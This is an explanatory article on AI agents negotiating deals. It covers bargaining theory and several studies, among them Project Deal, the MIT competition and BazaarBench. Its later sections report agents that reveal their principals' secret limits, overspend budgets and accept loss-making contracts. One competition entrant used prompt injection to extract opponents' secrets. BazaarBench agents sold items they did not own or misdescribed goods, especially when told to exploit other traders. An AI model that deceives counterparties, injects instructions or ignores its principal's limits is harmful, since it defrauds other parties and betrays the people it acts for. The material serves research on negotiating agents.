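A high first price tends to pull the final price up, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025, with each model playing buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The model that got the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then lowered its price in measured steps. The buyer that conceded fastest got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. The models differ in many ways besides their opening offers, so the tournament can't show that the openings caused these results.

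An agent can also give too much away in its opening. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had each of four OpenAI models negotiate 100 house sales against a copy of itself. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. People in an earlier experiment with the same house typically settled at $230,000, midway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. With three of the four models, the sellers often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

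The same models made poor use of leverage, meaning good alternatives to the deal or less time pressure than the other side. In further versions of the sale, Shah and colleagues told the agents which side was strong or weak in these respects. The median price was the same with a strong seller as with a weak one for both GPT-4.1-nano ($235,000) and GPT-4o-mini ($225,000). o4-mini's price moved in the wrong direction, from $226,300 with a strong seller to $235,000 with a weak one.

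The paper concludes that better models don't bargain better, but it tested only small, cheap ones. The prices for human bargainers come from the basic version of the sale, so it is unclear how well people would have used the same leverage.

### Reading replies and giving ground

Each reply contains a price and usually a message. The price is normally better evidence than the message, because an agent can write "this is my final offer" without being bound by it.

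Concessions can reveal more than a principal would like. Say the desk seller's agent opens at $120 and in each round gives up a quarter of the distance to its $60 floor. Its offers are $120, $105 and $93.75. The steps are $15 and $11.25, so each is three quarters of the one before, and a series that keeps shrinking at that rate ends at

120 − 15 / (1 − 0.75) = 60.

A buyer's agent that suspects the pattern behind the seller's offers can work out the seller's floor price from three of them. This is harder if the seller's agent varies how much it lowers its price each time.

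Language models seem to be poor at this kind of inference. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against a program whose price limit, urgency and attitude were hidden. The program chose its moves by fixed rules with some randomness, and a language model put them into words. In some versions the wording reflected the program's attitude, and in others it revealed little.

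All 13 models earned less with the informative wording, by up to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus, although it should have helped them. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led the models to concede too much, and pressure also disrupted their bargaining. The models' estimates of their opponent generally did not improve over ten rounds.

The researchers then supplied the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's play and the best possible play. Revealing the actual traits closed the whole gap, so the model could apparently use known traits much better than probabilities.

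The differences between the models barely showed in the number of deals they made. Twelve of the thirteen models reached agreement in more than 93% of the cases where a deal was possible, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, got 19%, less than the 39% that a simple rule got by giving up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

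### Patience and the split

The standard answer to how quickly an agent should concede comes from a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal less valuable. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 90 cents now. In the basic model, both sides have full information, including each other's limits and patience.

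A responder accepts any offer worth at least as much as refusing it and making the next offer. Let *x* be the first proposer's share and *y* the share the other side would get if it were proposing. With discount factors δ₁ for the first proposer and δ₂ for the other side,

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x,

which gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

When both factors are 0.9, this simplifies to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 52.6%. If the desk seller goes first, the opening offer is $81.05 and the buyer accepts. Refusing would get the buyer $21.05 of surplus one round later, which is worth $18.95 now, the same as the surplus from accepting.

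A slightly more patient seller gets a much larger share. If the seller's discount factor is 0.95 and the buyer's is still 0.9, the seller's share is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or 69%, and the price rises to $87.59. The seller gets this price without waiting, because both sides can work out in advance who would lose more from a delay.

Actual delay hurts both agents. With discount factors of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the same deal in round one. The delay loses 19% of the surplus, or $7.60 for the desk. In Rubinstein's model this delay never happens, because the first agent always makes an offer that the other accepts.

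### Why secret limits cause failed deals

Now suppose each side keeps its limit secret. The seller's floor is equally likely to be $60 or $95, and the buyer's ceiling is equally likely to be $65 or $100. A deal is worthwhile in three of the four combinations, with surpluses of $40, $5 and $5. A procedure that never missed a worthwhile deal would create an average surplus of $12.50 per negotiation.

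Such a procedure must give a $100 buyer a reason not to pose as a $65 buyer. A $100 buyer who did so would get the desk half the time, whenever the seller's floor was $60, and would pay at most $65. The buyer would gain at least $35 on each of those sales, or $17.50 on average, so an honest $100 buyer must gain at least as much. By the same reasoning, a $60 seller must gain at least $17.50 on average from being honest.

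Each of these types occurs half the time, so the two sides together need an average of $17.50 per negotiation, but the deals create only $12.50. Unless an outsider pays the missing $5, some worthwhile deals must fail.

The 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, mentioned earlier, generalizes this result. It applies whenever the two limits can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges and either side can refuse the deal, unless someone subsidizes the trade. It also covers an overlap check like NegotiateAI's, because growers and buyers have reason to misstate their limits in their own favor.

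In practice, part of the loss is delay. A buyer who will pay at most $65 can prove it only by refusing prices that a buyer willing to pay $100 would accept, and this uses up rounds. Something similar happens in real markets. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which sellers lowered their offers and buyers raised theirs as bargaining continued, and more patient buyers paid less.

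### Nine models and 9,840 negotiations

Liang and Xu compared language models with an equilibrium that allows for private information. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely.

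An order equal to average demand maximizes the two agents' joint profit, which is about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. The payment only determines how they split that profit.

The study ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Its main results come from 2,160 of these, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and earned 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit. They lost most of the remaining 4.6% by agreeing on the wrong quantities, and the rest through failed or loss-making deals.

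| | Agreements | Average rounds | Joint profit captured | After the cost of delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship models** | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| **Mid-tier models** | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| **Baseline models** | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| **All models** | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| **Equilibrium** | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

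In equilibrium, a buyer who goes first gets a deal in the first round. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Equilibrium bargaining therefore takes 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98, partly because sellers who went first proposed about 60 units on average, which was halfway between the two possible order sizes and wrong for both kinds of buyer.

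Liang and Xu gave the agents discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9, and at those values, delay alone cost 21% to 34% of the possible profit. The flagship models created the most profit but also took the longest, so they did no better than the others once delay was included.

These losses depend on numbers the researchers wrote into the prompt. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so two extra rounds would cost a real company almost nothing. Liang and Xu therefore call the discounted figures a stress test. Delay becomes costly if a manager has to approve every offer, or if the goods spoil quickly, as strawberries do. Phone negotiations routinely use up half the shelf life of fresh produce, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, whereas NegotiateAI takes 22 seconds to get from a match to a proposed deal.

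### Patience as a setting

The discount factor in an agent's instructions need not reflect how much delay actually hurts its principal. A company that needs a deal soon can still tell its agent to bargain patiently. Liang and Xu found that these prompted discount factors affected the division of profit more than anything else they varied. Buyers got 71% of the profit when they were the more patient side (a discount factor of 0.9 against the seller's 0.4) and 40% when the seller was more patient.

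The direction agrees with the theory, but the models stayed much closer to an even split than the equilibrium shares of about 91% and 13%. Going first made little difference, even though the agents were told in the prompt that the proposer gets the larger share.

In Liang and Xu's analysis, all the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in who got what, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained share. The rest of the variation came from other sources, including chance and which company's model was bargaining.

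Exaggerating a seller agent's patience in its prompt can help if the seller is fairly impatient. When the seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better with 0.9 in the prompt. When the true factor was already 0.9, giving the true value produced the best average result with all nine. The best choice for buyers is less clear. With a true factor of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more when the prompt understated their patience, the opposite of what Rubinstein's formula suggests.

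This is harder to use in practice. Both agents in the experiment were given both discount factors, so changing one agent's factor also changed what its opponent believed. A company can edit only its own agent's prompt, and the other side has no reason to believe an agent that claims to be endlessly patient.

### Accepting a bad deal

An agent should walk away from any deal that leaves its principal worse off. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, 19.2% of the baseline models' agreements lost money for one side, although the instructions forbade it. Two older models without built-in step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), accounted for most of these.

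One seller offered 45 units for $900, saying the price would "respect your budget" while covering costs, although the units cost $1,350 to make. A buyer paid $2,400 for 40 units it could expect to resell for about $2,161, after reasoning privately that this left a small profit.

Agents make fewer such mistakes when the limit is a single number. A third of the listings in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament had no price that suited both sides. In those cases, buyers agreed to a losing price at most 0.4% of the time, and sellers at most 2.3%. Liang and Xu's buyers, by contrast, had to estimate revenue from uncertain demand to tell whether an offer was acceptable, which leaves more room for error. Ordinary software can do the same calculation and block a losing contract, so a company has little reason to rely on the model's arithmetic.

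Training an agent to hold out for better terms can make it walk away too often. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Further training by trial and error with rewards restored the number of deals but lost some of the increase in surplus share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

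A deal above the reservation price may still be worth refusing if a better one is likely. In NegotiateAI, a supervising program compares each provisional agreement with the other negotiations under way. If an agreement is worth $10 and there is an 80% chance that another buyer will pay $14, waiting is worth $11.20 on average. The program sends its choice to a person, who can approve, change or reject it. That gives the principal a last chance to catch a mistake in the original instructions.

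### Which tactics won the MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers led from MIT ran a tournament in which people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports 278 entrants from more than 40 countries and 180,098 negotiations (182,812 in the final version, published in 2026). In the prize round, the agents bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The rental and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who needs to move in early might accept a higher rent.

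Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and attention to one's own interests). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Among completed deals in the rental and job negotiations, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents gained more when they reached a deal, but more of their negotiations ended without one.

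An agent's average gain is its chance of a deal multiplied by its gain from a deal. In an invented example, a friendly agent selling the desk closes 90% of its sales at a gain of $18, so it earns $16.20 on average. A tougher agent closes 70% at a gain of $22 and earns $15.40. Small changes in these figures would reverse the order, so the competition doesn't show that friendly agents always earn more. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

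The overall winner relied on preparation. Its instructions required it to work through its goals, its walk-away price, the other side's likely priorities and several possible strategies before making an offer, and to keep all this hidden. It earned the most points in the negotiations with several issues, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings of any agent. Another agent claimed a lot of value by using prompt injection to get its opponents' secrets, but it ranked near the bottom for satisfaction.

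The scoring helps explain these rankings, because satisfaction counted towards the prizes and a ruthless agent could earn plenty of money and still lose. The satisfaction ratings came from AI counterparts, and in a check they correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.58). The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written instructions that were better in other ways too.

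Wording seems to matter less when agents exchange formal offers. When Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment without messages, the agreement rate fell only from 98.9% to 96.4%. But their agents bargained over a simple contract with known formulas. In a job negotiation, an agent needs to ask what the other side wants before it can find a good trade.

### Newer models and repeat business

AI companies have since replaced even the best models in these studies. The finding that some models accept loss-making contracts will probably become outdated first, because the flagship models in Liang and Xu's main experiment accepted none. Such contracts may persist wherever companies use old or very cheap models to save money. Models' weakness at reading an opponent seems more likely to last, because Zhang and colleagues still found it in models from 2026.

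When Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with the price histories of 831 Amazon products, the opponent's tone did less harm to the models' results, apparently because the models had a market price to rely on. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same, so the invented prices alone don't explain the original results.

People are not clearly better negotiators than language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading language models in the same bargaining games, which had more than two players. People and models created similar total surplus, though the models bargained more conservatively. Specialised statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected.

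Like most systems in which two companies' agents would bargain, NegotiateAI has no live results, because it has not yet run a pilot with real growers and buyers. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says it reached agreement in more than 90% of 182,812 simulations, but that is exactly the number of negotiations in the final version of the MIT competition. The rate may therefore come from that competition, in which agents bargained over chairs, rents and jobs.

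Repeated business is an even larger gap. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, and Liang and Xu's agents also bargained over one contract at a time. A company that buys from the same supplier every year has to care about the next deal. Suppose each year's contract creates $40 of surplus, the two sides normally split it evenly, and next year's money is worth 90% of this year's. The relationship's future is then worth

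20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $180

to the buyer. An agent that squeezes out an extra $10 this year does harm if it raises the chance of losing an irreplaceable supplier by more than about 5.6 percentage points. An agent that sees only the current contract will count the $10 as a success.

Repeated negotiations give each side a record of the other's behaviour. A supplier that has seen a buyer's agent concede in the last round three years running can wait for that concession. The buyer could change the agent's instructions each year to avoid this, but the supplier may value a customer whose behaviour it can predict. Vaccaro and colleagues leave open whether the advantage of warmth would grow as trust builds, or whether agents would do better by switching between warmth and firmness.

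## What happens when one side has the stronger agent

A competent negotiating agent can still get its user a poor price if the other side has a better agent. This differs from a task like programming, where an agent that writes working code has done its job even if another agent could have done it better.

Take the desk again, with a seller who will accept $60 and a buyer who will pay $100. In a very simple model, the two agents' skills push the price away from the midpoint:

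price = 80 + k(s_seller − s_buyer),

where the s terms measure bargaining skill and k is the number of dollars that one unit of skill is worth. (The price must stay between $60 and $100.) If k is $5, a buyer's agent with a skill of 3 pays $75 to a seller's agent with a skill of 2, and $85 to one with a skill of 4. If both sides upgrade by the same amount, the price doesn't move at all.

A stronger agent can gain by outbargaining its opponent, and it may also find deals that a weaker agent would miss. The gains from outbargaining disappear once the opponent catches up. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests based on business-school scenarios, relies on this effect. Its tests get harder as the counterpart gets stronger, so models outgrow them more slowly than they would outgrow a fixed list of questions.

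### Project Deal

The best evidence from trades in real goods comes from Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. The company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude, its language model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic built each agent's instructions from the answers. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack, and nobody could step in or approve anything.

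Anthropic ran four of these markets at once, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that the employees later brought in their things and exchanged them. They didn't find out which market it was until they had answered a survey. There, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

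The comparison is convincing because people were assigned Opus or Haiku at random, so those with Opus were no more likely to be keen traders or to own nicer things. Many people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
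| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for an item's chance of selling is just above that threshold, and the p-value for satisfaction is well above it.

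A couple of dollars mattered in this market, where the median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. On these estimates, an item would fetch about $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. Some gaps were much larger. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several interested agents bid up the price. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and sold it for $35.

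The estimates also fit the simple model above. If both sides of a deal switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's switch would raise the price by $2.68 and the buyer's would lower it by $2.45, leaving it only $0.23 higher.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from other Opus agents, but this $5.55 gap overstates the effect of facing a weaker buyer. It is more than twice the $2.45 gap that Anthropic estimated for the same items, so the two groups of buyers were probably buying different things. Even the smaller estimate may be too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding promising trades, some of its apparent bargaining skill was really skill at searching, which also benefits the user.

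Instructions about bargaining style had little effect. One employee wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold.

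In the MIT competition, by contrast, entrants wrote their own instructions, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that dominant agents claimed more value per deal. Anthropic's interviews may have evened out differences in how well people can instruct a model, and its sample of 69 people was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Whether the losers noticed

Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4 can still include unfair deals, because those that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. However, the satisfaction ratings showed no clear gap either.

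The survey also asked people to rank everything they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. A split like that could easily be chance (p = 0.345). But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant. The survey therefore suggests that people didn't notice much difference, but it could have missed a real preference.

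A single deal is hard to judge, because someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 can't see that another agent would have got $65. Employees in Project Deal could compare the four sets of results, which no ordinary customer can do, but a company that makes thousands of similar deals can try two models and compare their average results.

Project Deal has obvious limits. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap belongings with their colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. Professional sellers might have exploited a weak agent much more. Both models came from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model is worth having. Liang and Xu found that the stronger model won within one company's range, but Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships.

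### Cars, houses and phones

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues simulated larger purchases. They collected retail prices for 100 real products, including vehicles, electronics and property, and sampled 50 for the main experiment. Each of nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At that lowest budget, the right move was to refuse the deal.

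OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got better prices as both buyer and seller, across six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But getting better prices didn't guarantee the most profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-4.1 made the most profit overall, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

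Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a mismatch between agents by having DeepSeek-R1 bargain with a copy of itself as a baseline, then replacing one side with a weaker model.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Average payment compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
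| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

Sellers lost far more than buyers from having a weak agent, at least partly because of the set-up. The baseline discount was only about 6%, so a buyer whose agent got no discount would have paid only about 6% more. A seller's agent could lower the price by much more than that, to the wholesale cost or below.

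The 14% is the fall in the average payment, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit and the paper itself uses similar language. The loss of profit would be larger. A shop that pays $80 for something and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of its revenue but 70% of its profit. The average payment in the baseline was $1.4 million, so houses dominate these percentages, which may be a poor guide to the price of a phone.

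### Broken budgets, overpayment and deadlock

Some agents lost money for their users without any help from a clever opponent. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought it. (Whether the user would have to honour that purchase is a legal question.)

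Models that bargained well did not necessarily obey their users' limits. o3 exceeded its budget 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. Seller agents sometimes accepted less than the goods had cost them. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of cases when it faced buyers with the lowest budgets.

When the budget was generous, several models also paid more than the listed retail price while staying within budget. Typically the seller's agent asked about the budget early on, and the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller's agent then quoted a price near that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted.

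Agents with more money also seemed to bargain less hard. The average discount fell as budgets rose, and was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that drop is automatic, because a buyer who keeps to a low budget can only buy at a low price. But Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget.

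Another failure was deadlock, where the agents used up all 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal. This was most common among weak buyers with low budgets, which kept requesting a discount after the seller had offered its lowest price. The harm is mostly wasted computing, which a rule that ends the talks after a few repeated offers would fix.

The models in this study are now old, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to improve the instructions they gave them, so agents today would probably go over budget less often. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI in June 2025 that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

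### Stronger models against each other

If all the leading models became good enough, they might settle on the same sensible way of bargaining, and the choice between them wouldn't matter much. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models available in late 2025. In the main game, a seller with a cost of 40 bargained with a buyer willing to pay up to 60. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six.

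The models differed in how well they negotiated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked second as a seller but did clearly worse as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. GPT-4.1 was a much better negotiator than GPT-4.1 mini, even though the two have similar scores on general reasoning tests.

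Even the strongest models had habits that an opponent could exploit. In another 100 games between copies of the same model, the researchers set the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40. Opening prices bunched at round numbers, especially 50, rather than rising smoothly with the cost. The opening price also closely predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. A buyer's agent that expected an opening price of 50 could plan its reply in advance.

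Ríos and colleagues conclude that some frontier models systematically exploit weaker ones. The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro against GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, including in a game about splitting a sum of money. Among the larger models, the results depended more on which model was buying and which was selling. A user choosing between two leading models would need to know how each performs in the role it will play.

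### Will unequal agents make people more unequal?

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that differences in who can use agents, how good the agents are and how many a person can run could all become differences in wealth and power. Earlier tools such as spreadsheets also divided people, but they didn't bargain for their users. An agent can act directly against another person's agent, and a company that can afford thousands of agents can pursue thousands of people at once.

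Sharp and colleagues expect companies to offer basic agents cheaply and charge more for better planning, greater reliability or more tools. Large firms may also have private data that makes their agents better, which attracts more customers and brings in more data. If the losses from using a weaker agent are as hard to see as they were in Project Deal, customers won't complain or switch. Those losses could add up, since a household that overpaid by 2% on $30,000 of negotiated purchases a year would lose $600.

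Optimists compare a mediocre agent with having no skilled negotiator, which is most people's situation now and often means paying the asking price. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly wealthy people get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could challenge an unfair charge that its user would never have had time to dispute. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, is also optimistic in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

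The comparison should also count the user's time. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, treats users as trading off the quality of a decision against the effort it takes. Someone who hates haggling may be happy to let an agent do it, even at a price $2.45 worse than the best agent could get. That person is better off than before, even though the other side has gained more.

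Falling prices for AI models make it cheaper for both sides to upgrade, but they don't guarantee that the two agents are equally good. Suppose a better agent costs an extra $2 per deal and shifts the price by $5 in its user's favor. If only the buyer pays for it, the buyer gains $3. If both sides pay for it, the price returns to where it started and each side is $2 worse off. If the upgrade costs two cents, both sides can have it and each loses only two cents. But even when last year's best model is nearly free, a side that uses it is still at a disadvantage against a side that uses this year's.

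A stronger agent is less of an advantage if extra skill eventually stops improving results. Sharp and colleagues accept that a cheap agent may become good enough for most everyday tasks. In bargaining, good alternatives also protect a shopper. If three shops sell the same kettle, an agent that can compare their prices doesn't need to outwit any of them. Skill matters more for a used car, a salary or a house, which are hard to compare and involve larger sums. A weak agent could therefore be fine for groceries but lose its user money on these larger deals.

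Equal access to the best model might not produce equal results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, and the agents' outcomes varied at least as much as those of ordinary negotiations between people. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. People differed considerably in their ability to make an agent pursue their goals, which the paper calls "machine fluency".

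Using an agent could still help people who bargain badly themselves. The agents weren't told their users' gender or personality, yet these traits predicted the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Some people who do badly in person may therefore do well through an agent, while some confident hagglers may write poor instructions. An interview like Anthropic's could help people who struggle to write instructions, since answering questions is easier than writing a strategy.

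Sharp and colleagues also discuss guaranteeing everyone an adequate agent, through a public service or subsidies for private ones. They warn that a single official provider could lock people in and weaken competition. A guaranteed minimum would help people who have no agent, but it would not by itself limit what a richer opponent could buy.

### What evidence would settle it

The experiments so far show that a weak model can cost its user money against a strong one. They don't show that poorer people will end up with the weak models, or that they would do better without an agent. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking agent use by income and region, the performance gap between free and paid agents, and how agents of different quality fare against each other in controlled tests.

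Those measures would help, but prices from a live market would be the most useful evidence. A large marketplace could randomly offer customers no agent, a free agent or a premium one, then record their incomes, what they paid for the same goods and how long each purchase took. It would also need to count failed purchases, since an agent can improve its average price by walking away from difficult deals. Repeating the trial each year would show whether the gap shrinks as models get cheaper.

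If customers with the free agent did worse than those with no agent, the pessimists would have a strong case. If the free agent beat having no agent and got prices within a few cents of the premium agent's, most of the worry would go away. The result would be harder to judge if the free agent saved its users money but the premium agent saved its richer users much more. Poorer customers would be better off than before but further behind richer ones, and price data alone wouldn't be enough to decide which should count for more.

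## How agents deceive and manipulate each other

A language model works by continuing a text. Before an agent writes its next message, its software assembles one document from the principal's instructions, the conversation so far and any web pages or files the agent has opened. In a negotiation, the counterpart has written a large part of what the model reads.

Older competitive software doesn't have this weakness. The pricing scripts behind the $23 million fly book read only each other's prices, and a poker program reads only cards and bets. An opponent can mislead such a program but can't give it new orders. A language model receives both orders and offers as text. Developers label the source of each piece of text and train models to obey only the principal, but this training produces only a tendency, which the right text can sometimes override.

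### Four routes

A dishonest or merely shrewd seller of the $60 desk could influence a buyer's agent in four ways.

| Route | Example | Why it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing within the rules | "I can't go below $85" | The buyer can't see the seller's limit |
| False statement of fact | "Solid oak", when the desk is chipboard | The buyer pays before seeing the desk |
| Exploiting a fixed bias | Making sure the desk appears first in a list | Some models favour certain positions, whatever is in them |
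| Prompt injection | A listing with text that poses as an order from the buyer | The model mistakes the seller's words for its principal's |

Experienced negotiators expect bluffs about the other side's limits and discount them, but a lie about the goods can be fraud. An agent can also exploit another agent's bias without saying anything false. Some tactics combine a lie with a bias. A fake award, for example, is a false claim that works better on a model biased toward awards.

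### Bluffs

In the supply contracts that Liang and Xu simulated, a buyer with high demand could gain by posing as one with low demand. Agents for high-demand buyers ordered 7.1% fewer units than would have maximised the joint profit. This is consistent with posing, but Liang and Xu point out that it isn't proof, since a cautious or confused buyer might also order too little.

An agent can test whether a low bid is a bluff. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent with a list price of $34.99 and three buyers who all opened between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never spoke to the buyer who could have paid $40.11. After training, it quoted the list price to all three and compared their reactions. These are only two transcripts, but comparing reactions is a sensible way to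 handle three suspiciously similar bids.

### False statements about the goods

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 agents and recorded who owned each item and its true condition. After 30 simulated days, it put one of five test models in charge of 20 agents for another week.

When test sellers were instructed to be honest, 15.4% of their agreed deals still went through with an item that was unavailable or worse than described. Most of these cases seem to come from selling one item to two buyers. That could be carelessness, because the marketplace didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. With added instructions to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

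Sales targets and deadlines led agents to agree 32% more deals. They also raised the number of attempts to promise one item to several buyers by 51%, from 71 to 107, even though nobody had asked the agents to cheat.

Instructions to cheat raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly because agents sold things they had never owned. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results as if buyers' inspections had exposed every missing or overstated item and the buyers had refused to pay. Earnings fell to $18.18 with the instructions and $17.65 without them, so nearly all the advantage disappeared. Real inspections, however, would miss some problems. The instructions also reduced the share of agreed deals that went through from 83% to 56%. Most buyers were better off without the failed deals, though some might have accepted a scratched phone at a lower price.

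### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

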